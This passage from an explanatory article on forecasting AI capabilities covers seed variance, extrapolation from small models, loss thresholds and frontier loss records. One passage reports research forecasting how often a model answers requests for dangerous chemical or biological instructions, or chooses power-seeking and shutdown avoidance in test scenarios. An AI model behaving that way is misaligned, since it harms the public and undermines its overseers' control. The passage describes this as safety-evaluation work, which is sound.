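A model's chance of acquiring the ability can change during training. Suppose half of the successful runs at size 3 acquire it in the first half of training. If a model still lacks the ability at the halfway point, its chance of acquiring it by the end has fallen from 30% to 18%. Some tasks have a clearer cut-off. In one set of experiments in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), runs either started to improve before step 18,000 or never did, and none started to improve between steps 40,000 and 200,000. Under memoryless guessing, a long wait would not change the chance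 of success.

### Reasons to expect less randomness

Measurements taken during a run may predict timing that otherwise looks like chance. Well before the copying skill appeared, Howe's precursor ranked the thirty runs in almost the order in which they would acquire it. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar sequence of events in models of six sizes, with three seeds each. The step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but a change in a measure of the model's internal representations came first in all 54 cases. That consistency is encouraging, but a signal that always comes first may still leave the timing very uncertain.

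Internal differences between runs can also appear well before they can be used to predict final scores. Van der Wal and colleagues found two unusual runs among their ten largest models, both with sudden spikes in loss and poor final scores. The weight statistics of these runs diverged from those of the others long before the scores fell. But the researchers needed statistics from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final scores reliably.

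Van der Wal and colleagues describe training as "largely stable", with similar average benchmark scores across seeds. This is compatible with the scattered dates that Baherwani and colleagues found in the same family of models, because an average over many questions hides differences on individual questions. If a model had an independent 30% chance of being able to answer each of 1,000 questions, its total score would nearly always fall between 27% and 33%. Runs of the same size did disagree on many individual answers, with agreement only about halfway between chance and perfect. Averaging steadies the score less when many questions depend on one shared skill, as they did in the MMLU experiment, where a model that had not learned the answer format failed on everything.

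Larger models also differ less from one seed to another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions became less alike as the models began to use context, then slowly grew more alike again. This second phase was faster in larger models, while the smallest models' predictions differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. For rare words, predictions differed more at the end than at the start.

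*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that this disagreement falls as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a model ten times larger has only 17% to 37% less of it. In the Pythia models the paper examined, the disagreement shrank most slowly on the tokens that were hardest to predict.

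Even if results differ less between training runs as models get larger, new abilities might not become much easier to forecast. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, runs usually differed most at sizes where the ability was just becoming learnable, and often had similar results again at larger sizes. The largest existing models are likely to be in that first range for any ability that only they can learn, however large they are.

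### The cost of repeating large runs

Direct evidence about the largest models would require training them several times. *Pythia* (2023) rules out repeating even its own models, which have at most 12 billion parameters. It estimates that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million and calls this "ruinously expensive". *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for models of up to 3.1 billion parameters and notes that such repetition is uncommon at this scale.

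The few larger sets of repeated runs still use models far from the frontier. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found large differences in benchmark accuracy, even with the data order fixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the effect of a change in training was about the same across three seeds at 3 billion parameters. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models. Few groups can afford to repeat larger runs, so nobody knows how much chance affects the timing of abilities in the most advanced models.

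A method that takes less compute is to train one model part of the way, then continue from that checkpoint several times with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with small models and estimate that copies which separate halfway through training disagree 63% less than fully independent runs. The method would therefore understate how much independent runs differ. But the lower level of disagreement is the relevant one for forecasting a run that is already halfway through, because the copies share that first half. The study measured disagreement in predicting text, and whether the same holds for when new abilities appear is still untested.

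## Predicting large models from small ones

Small models are cheap enough that a developer can train a series of them with the same recipe, measure how well each one does a task, and extend the trend to a size nobody has trained yet. This method predicts loss well, but it has had mixed results for abilities.

### GPT-4 and the coding problems

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts. One was of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula

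loss = *aC*^*b* + *c*

to smaller models, where *C* is training compute and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. None of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and it was very accurate.

The other forecast was of an ability. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that

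−(average of ln pass rate) ≈ α*C*^(−*k*)

where α and *k* are positive constants. This is close to what the 2023 metric argument implies. If an answer needs *L* correct tokens, the negative logarithm of its success rate is *L* times the loss per token, so it should fall as a power law when the loss does.

OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's result on each group, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

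OpenAI used only problems that every model in the series, even the smallest, solved at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The 15 hardest problems, which OpenAI left out, most resemble an ability that small models lack.

An average of log pass rates also differs from the score people usually quote, the overall pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 10% each have the same average logarithm as one at 1% and one at 100%, but the model passes 10% of attempts in the first case and about half in the second.

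OpenAI also reported a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend would have failed. The model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this is hard because good bets win and bad bets lose in all the prompt's worked examples, but the model is then given a bet whose outcome does not match its odds, such as a good bet that lost. A model that has learned to judge by the outcome will get this wrong.

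Accuracy on this task had been falling as models got larger, but GPT-4 did better than the earlier models. Someone extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI gives this as an example of capabilities that "remain hard to predict".

### Measuring very low success rates

OpenAI published few details of its method. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the first open attempt at something similar. They suspected that small models improve at many tasks long before an ordinary test can detect it.

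Suppose a model passes a test in 1 of every 100,000 attempts. In 100 attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of scoring zero. But its pass rate is only about 16 doublings below 50%. A larger model that passes 1 time in 1,000 is nearly seven doublings closer, but it will still usually score zero in 100 attempts.

The PassUntil method keeps sampling answers until a fixed number, usually one or two, have passed. The estimated pass rate is passes divided by attempts. In practice, sampling stopped after about 100,000 attempts, so the method could measure very low pass rates but not arbitrarily low ones. An estimate from one pass is also rough. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the first pass will come within 10,000 attempts about 10% of the time, making the estimate at least ten times the true rate.

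Hu and colleagues derived a link function from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters *N*, then

pass rate = exp(−*cN*^(−α))

Each tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies the negative logarithm of the pass rate by the same factor. In the invented example below, the forecaster has measured the pass rates of only the two smallest models and calculated the rest.

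| Parameters | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate | Chance of no passes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 11.5 | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 6.9 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10 billion | 4.1 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 100 billion | 2.5 | 8.3% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 billion | 1.5 | 22% | Almost 0 |

An ordinary test would probably detect no capability at the first two model sizes, but if the formula is right, those two sizes are enough to determine the whole curve.

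The researchers trained two series of models, fitted the formula to those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. They first fitted one curve to each benchmark's average. Because easy problems improve earlier than hard ones, they then fitted a separate curve to each problem. For the hardest problems, which had too few passes to fit a curve, they extrapolated the loss on the correct answer and converted it to a pass rate.

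| Task | Actual pass rate | Prediction from one curve | Prediction from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 0.05% error in the first row, which is the best of these results. The same method's prediction was 19% too high on Emoji Movie, a task of naming films from emojis. Still, every prediction was close enough to be useful, and the pass rates were too low for many ordinary tests to detect. However, the forecasts covered only a small increase in scale, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters and about 2.6 times as much training compute as the largest model used for fitting.

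PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, because guessing already succeeds 25% of the time if there are four options. Detecting an improvement from 25% to 25.001% would take several billion independent attempts.

### When improvement speeds up

Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight tasks that required following unusual patterns in a prompt. On five of them, the pass rate rose faster than the formula allows, and the gap grew with model size. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. They fitted curves to the results on the first five tasks afterwards, but did not predict those results.

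A common explanation for sudden gains is that a task has many steps that must all succeed. Hu and colleagues proved that this can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then holds back the whole task, so progress on this scale slows down or stays steady.

They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that the best one determines its success. Suppose one mechanism has a pass rate of exp(−10*N*^(−0.2)) and another has exp(−100*N*^(−0.7)), where *N* is size relative to the smallest model. In the smallest model, the first mechanism succeeds 0.005% of the time. In a model ten times larger, it succeeds 0.18% of the time, while the second succeeds only about twice in a billion attempts. Someone extending the trend from these two models would forecast a pass rate of 8% for a model 1,000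 times the size of the smallest. The actual rate would be 45%, because the second mechanism would have overtaken the first.

Their two-mechanism curve fitted the data better, but they call their test of this explanation superficial. If the explanation is right, measuring low pass rates more precisely won't always help, because small models may succeed through a different mechanism than large ones.

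### Training small models on the task

If every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend in the scores to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from such models. *Finetuning* means training a model further on examples of a particular task. They found that finetuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, and therefore while weaker, than models that see only a few examples in their prompt. The more examples the researchers used for finetuning, the earlier this happened. Their method has four steps:

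1. Take several checkpoints of a small model that scores at chance, and finetune copies of each on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples *D*, estimate the loss *E* at which scores start to rise. The formula for the score is *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*, which is flat until the loss falls to *E* and then rises in a straight line.
3. Fit a rule for how this threshold depends on the number of examples, *E* = *k*(ln *D*)^α + *C*.
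4. Extend the rule down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without finetuning.

In practice they fitted steps 2 and 3 together. They used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to predict when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models in the same family would begin to succeed. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss.

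To test how early the method would have worked, the researchers withheld the small model's later checkpoints. On MMLU, they could predict success using models with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 2.3 for CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA (commonsense questions). The GSM8K figure is based on the earliest successful forecast, although a forecast made with slightly more compute narrowly failed.

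This is good evidence that finetuning can reveal a threshold before ordinary scores improve. But the larger models already existed, so the researchers were predicting withheld results rather than future ones. They also compared several formulas on the same four tasks and found that leaving out the logarithm in step 3 gave worse predictions.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" also made a prediction about APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. It predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but no larger LLaMA 2 model existed to test this. The predicted threshold was only about 0.15 below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss, so an error of 0.1 in loss, which would have counted as a success on the other tasks, could correspond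 to a large error in model size.

The method requires a set of training examples, so someone must already know what the task is and what good answers look like. Snell and colleagues also warn that finetuning may help less with abilities that combine many skills, such as the abilities agents need. They do not know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something the model could already do.

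### Rare behaviours in an existing model

A related method forecasts what a model will do over more queries, rather than what a larger model will do. A company might test a model on 1,000 queries before release and then receive millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a behaviour absent from the small test will appear among those millions.

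For each query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the behaviour, even if no sampled answer has done so. They convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. For a large class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score increases, once the score is high enough. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to find the score they expect only one query in 10,000 or 100,000 to exceed.

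The arithmetic is the same as in the invented pass-rate example, with the number of queries in place of model size. If the most effective 1 in 100 queries had a probability of at least 0.001%, and the most effective 1 in 1,000 had a probability of at least 0.1%, the forecast for the most effective 1 in 100,000 would be 8.3%.

Jones and colleagues tried this on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, so it is much more likely to make a model look safer than it is. But the better method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold,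 so some of its misses were very large. The researchers also tested choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice scenarios, where the average error in the predicted probability was 5 percentage points.

The forecasts covered up to about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. All the queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach after a failure. The method also does not predict what a new model will do, because a new model's probability of misbehaving on each query differs from the old model's.

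### The wrong answers matter too

Multiple-choice benchmarks are among the most widely used, but their scores are hard to extrapolate. In their 2024 follow-up to the mirage paper, Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve well-known benchmarks and found that one cause is the steps that turn probabilities into a score.

A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on which option it gives the highest probability. If the right answer out of four has a probability of 40% and the other three have 20% each, the model scores 1. If the right answer still has 40% but one wrong answer has 50%, the model scores 0. The probability of the right answer is therefore not always enough to calculate accuracy, although a probability above half of the total for all the options guarantees a score of 1.

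The probabilities of wrong answers also change with scale. A small model may give most of its probability to text that is not an option at all. As it learns what kind of answer the question calls for, plausible wrong answers become more likely along with the right one. This can produce results like these, which are invented:

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Score |
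|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| Medium | 10% | 15% | 0 |
| Large | 40% | 20% | 1 |

The right answer becomes steadily more likely, but the score falls and then recovers.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability is lost when a score depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. On the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability for all the options, and the correlations for accuracy were weaker still. The Brier score, a continuous measure often suggested as a replacement for accuracy, did not restore the lost predictability because it also depends on the wrong answers.

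Averaging over many questions doesn't simply cancel these effects, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if either is close to overtaking the right one. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong answer on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, which might make such predictions possible. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude.

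### Loss thresholds

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* avoids some of this difficulty by plotting scores against loss instead of model size. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on.

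On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. Nearly the same threshold for all four is surprising, because they include both exams and math problems, in two languages. Du and colleagues suggest that these four benchmarks are harder than the others.

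With a known threshold, a forecaster can use the scaling law for loss to work out the required model size. If the amount of training data is fixed and loss = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, the model reaches a threshold η when

*N* = *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α)

A small error in estimating the loss threshold matters far more for abilities that appear late, because their thresholds are closer to *L*∞, the lowest loss that any model could reach on that data. Suppose *L*∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3. If the true threshold is 2.15 and the forecaster thinks it is 2.2, the model will need to be 42% larger than predicted. If the true threshold is 1.75 and the forecaster thinks it is 1.8, the model will need to be ten times larger than predicted.

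But Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 from models that had already passed it. Scores stay flat while the loss is above the threshold, so they do not reveal where it is, and the threshold for MMLU need not apply to an ability that no model yet has. Snell and colleagues try to fill this gap by estimating *E*, which is a threshold of this kind. A threshold also applies only to one training set and one way of dividing text into tokens, because both affect the loss.

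### Breaks that have not happened yet

Some scaling curves are straight on logarithmic axes for a while, then bend and continue at a new slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves. With one bend, or *break*, it is

*y* = *a* + *bx*^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*)

Here *y* is a measure such as the error rate, and *x* is model size, compute or the amount of data. The break comes at *x* = *d*. The constant *c*₁ is the change in slope, and a smaller *f* makes the break sharper. The constant *a* is the limit that *y* approaches.

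The formula predicted withheld data well. In a comparison with four other formulas on existing collections of results, it extrapolated best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. However, the data used for fitting usually already included the region around a break.

In their experiment with four-digit addition, they trained networks on different numbers of examples, with more than 1,000 seeds at each number. The error rate began to fall much faster at about 415 examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when they gave it results from networks trained on at least 720 examples, about 70% more than the number at which the faster decline began.

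The reason is that *x*/*d* is small well before the break, so the last bracket in the formula is very close to 1, and *d*, *f* and *c*₁ have almost no effect on *y*. For example, if *f* = 0.1, *c*₁ = 2 and *a* = 0, the bracket lowers the error rate by only 0.02% halfway to the break (*x* = *d*/2). At *x* = 2*d*, it cuts the error rate to a quarter of what the earlier trend implies.

In principle, a forecaster with perfect measurements could detect that 0.02% and work out when the break will come. But if individual runs varied by 1%, it would take about 2,600 runs just to make the random error in their average as small as the effect. The forecaster would also have to be sure that the formula was exactly right. A forecaster with only one run per size cannot detect a break that has not happened yet.

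### How often abilities scale predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common these problems are. Using results from an earlier scaling study, they checked whether scores on each of 46 tasks followed a simple function of loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) fit this pattern. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly along an S-curve.

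This figure is the share of tasks where a simple curve fitted well, not the share of forecasts that came true. A curve that fits well might still fail at larger sizes, and someone who knew the mechanism might be able to predict one of the irregular tasks. The models were also fairly small. But the tasks were standard, so a forecaster can't assume that a new ability will follow a simple curve.

Results on the same task could also differ between studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found clear differences in three. CommonsenseQA scores rose smoothly in one study but went up and down in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. The reading test BoolQ showed no trend in one study, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Measuring loss on code instead of web text could reverse which training data seemed better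 for a given task.

Poor tuning causes some of the irregular results from small models. Before training, developers choose settings called *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are much more sensitive to these choices than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations they tried came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried 4 combinations at each size, they saw no scaling law for loss. With 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 they saw an accurate one that started at 4 million parameters.

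This is encouraging because a model that small trains in under an hour on one graphics processor. But the researchers warn against numerical extrapolation from such models, since small errors in the fit compound. They recommend using small models mainly to learn which designs improve with scale. Their approach also assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, provided the training data stays fixed. That assumption is consistent with what Du and colleagues found, but forecasters can't use it to work out which abilities will appear when models reach a lower loss than any so far.

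Other researchers look for *proxy tasks*, easier tasks whose results in small models correlate with a harder ability in large ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work using this approach that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. A proxy chosen because it correlated with past abilities still has to be tested on new ones. In Howe's experiments with the copying skill, early partial success was closely related to the full skill but was a poor guide to when the full skill would appear.

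### What the successful forecasts had in common

The successful forecasts met the five conditions for dating a jump, from naming the behaviour to knowing the threshold, in different ways.

| Forecast | What the researchers could measure early | How they extended it | How they knew when the behaviour would succeed | Largest successful extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, coding problems | Low pass rates, from many attempts | Power law in compute | They predicted the pass rate itself | 1,000 times the compute |
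| Hu and colleagues | Pass rates down to about 1 in 100,000 | Power law in model size | They predicted the pass rate itself | 1.6 times the parameters |
| Snell and colleagues | Scores after finetuning | Rule relating the threshold to the number of examples | They estimated the threshold from finetuned models | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
| Jones and colleagues | Small probabilities of a behaviour on each query | Straight line through the ten highest scores | They predicted the probability itself | About 1,000 times the queries |

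In every case, the researchers had specified the behaviour and could check automatically whether it occurred. Three of the four methods measured its success rate directly, at levels too low for an ordinary test to detect. Forecasters can then ask when the rate will reach 1%, 50% or any other level, so they don't have to find a separate measure of progress or guess a threshold. Direct measurement works only if the behaviour already happens occasionally.

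Only Snell and colleagues started from models with no useful success rate, and they also had to estimate the threshold. Their forecasts became unreliable beyond a two- to fourfold increase in compute. They note that this range is far smaller than OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation, which was for problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

Developers could use these methods on some of the abilities they worry about. For example, a developer could have small models try 100,000 times to exploit each of many software flaws, then fit a curve to the pass rates. The forecast will be too low if larger models succeed by a mechanism that contributes almost nothing in small ones, and it may be too high if one step is much harder than the rest. If no small model ever succeeds, the developer will learn only that the pass rate is probably below about 1 in 30,000, and will have no trend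 to extend.

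## Loss curves, capability trends and forecasts for frontier models

When researchers predict a large model's performance from smaller models, they normally keep the training recipe fixed and change only the scale. Developers of the most advanced models, called *frontier models*, change almost everything from one flagship to the next, including the data, the design, the amount of computation and the later stages of training. No scaling law covers such a series, so anyone who extends a trend across it assumes that these changes will together continue to produce progress at the same pace.

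For years, developers rarely published their models' loss, so outsiders had to rely mostly on benchmark scores. OpenAI released its loss records in November 2026, and Anthropic released its own in December.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns only to predict text. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's figures are for the loss after pretraining, measured on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

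In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argues that progress on this number is the key to understanding progress in AI. Pachocki sees most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence of a model that has learned to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of text. The two are equivalent because a token predicted with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so better predictions make smaller files. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main loss figures, and the last two columns below follow from them.

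| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Bits to store one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| A model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Start of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 | 50% | 1.01 |
| End of that range | 0.68 | 51% | 0.98 |

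These small differences in loss multiply over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage of this code about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody on Earth "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". OpenAI published the loss of 0.76 only after the major mathematical results were known, so the link between them is indeed an explanation after the fact.

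Pachocki's expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is closer to a forecast in advance, because it gives a level of loss ahead of time. But it names no ability, and "transformative" is so broad that almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it. To turn it into a test, someone would have to write down four things before a model reaches that range:

- The abilities, with a way to check each one. An example would be completing a six-month research project without help.
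- The conditions, meaning the same test code, the same way of counting tokens, and a stated amount of reinforcement learning and output per task.
- The outcomes that would count against the forecast, such as a model at 0.69 that lacks the ability, or one at 0.75 that already has it.
- A rival forecast based only on the date. AI models improve over time anyway, so loss is a useful guide only if it does better than a calendar.

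Even then the evidence would build up slowly, because only OpenAI can place models on this scale.

### The break in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) analyses the 13 models in OpenAI's record and fits two straight lines to the loss, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast, even with OpenAI's newest internal model left out of the fit. Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) adds that other fits give a speed-up of about four to ten times.

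A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At that rate, loss would have taken more than six years to fall from about 0.90 to 0.76, but OpenAI reached 0.76 during 2026. An ordinary scaling law would not have suggested a speed-up either, because when loss follows a power law, each further tenfold increase in computation lowers it by less than the one before.

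The progress measure itself changed pace. This affects Pachocki's expectation, because the date when a model reaches the range depends on which pace continues. METR's fastest and slowest fits appear below as multiples of 0.022.

| Assumed pace | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend of 2022 to 2025 | 0.022 | 33 months | 44 months |
| Average since GPT-3.5, over about four years | 0.058 | 12 months | 17 months |
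| Four times the old trend | 0.088 | 8 months | 11 months |
| Main fit since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |
| Ten times the old trend | 0.22 | 3 months | 4 months |

Whether the recent pace will last depends on what caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed perhaps five or six months later, which leaves enough time for another very large training run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements, and then used computing power it couldn't exploit before. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

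If gw is right, much of the steep fall in OpenAI's loss was catching up, and the average rate since GPT-3.5 may be a better guide to the next few years than the slope since February. Anthropic's record gives this some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company with no catching up to do should show a smaller change in slope. But Anthropic's loss apparently fell faster too, so catching up may not fully explain the steep fall in OpenAI's.

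The explanation also implies that people inside OpenAI could have predicted the break, though outsiders had only the flat line to go on. Researchers normally try an improvement on small models before using it in a flagship model, and scaling laws would then have let them estimate the new model's loss.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a plot of loss against training computation instead of release date, which would help to separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods. If the new models lie on the old curve, OpenAI mainly used more computation, and if they lie below it, its methods improved. Better methods clearly matter at Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to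 train, often much less, including models that advanced the frontier.

### Doubts about the measurement

Part of the break could come from a change of *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a piece of code into 250 tokens and the new one into 230. If GPT-4's loss is 0.91 per token, its total loss for the code is 227.5. A model that predicts the code equally well with 230 tokens has the same total loss, but its loss per token is 0.99. In this invented case, the change of tokenizer would cancel out all the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

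An uncorrected tokenizer change of this kind would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the earlier trend look too flat and the break too large. It would not explain the steep fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again in the opposite direction. Measuring loss per character instead of per token avoids the problem.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. The small test set is less of a problem because every model is tested on the same code. If the code is unusually easy, it is easy for all of them, so the differences between their results change less than the results themselves.

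Another worry is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on text in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested something close to this by measuring the loss of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, on web text, code and miscellaneous material. All of it was written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that the choice of code distorts OpenAI's graph, but doesn't rule this out, since OpenAI's models and test set are different.

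### Capability indices show no matching break

If lower loss translated directly into greater ability, abilities should also have started to improve faster in early 2026. Researchers usually check this with a *capability index*, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. METR also has one, the METR Capability Index.

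Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR report in a research note of 5 December 2026, described by Techkoll, that neither index shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. They had reason to expect one, because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. They suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output. A model that writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers can check its steps and try other approaches. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and both indices let models write at length.

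A capability index could rise steadily even if there were a break in the progress behind it. Suppose a hypothetical index gained 2 points a year from lower loss and 14 from better use of output before 2026. If those contributions then changed to 9 and 7, the index would still gain 16 points a year. But it would take a coincidence for one kind of progress to slow down just as the other sped up by about the same amount.

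METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Someone could test it by scoring the same models when they have to answer immediately. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026.

There is much better evidence that capability can rise while loss barely changes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to Pachocki's proposal that developers base safety limits partly on loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and an author of early work on scaling laws, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives his figures, which use Anthropic's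 own version of the capability index.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 |

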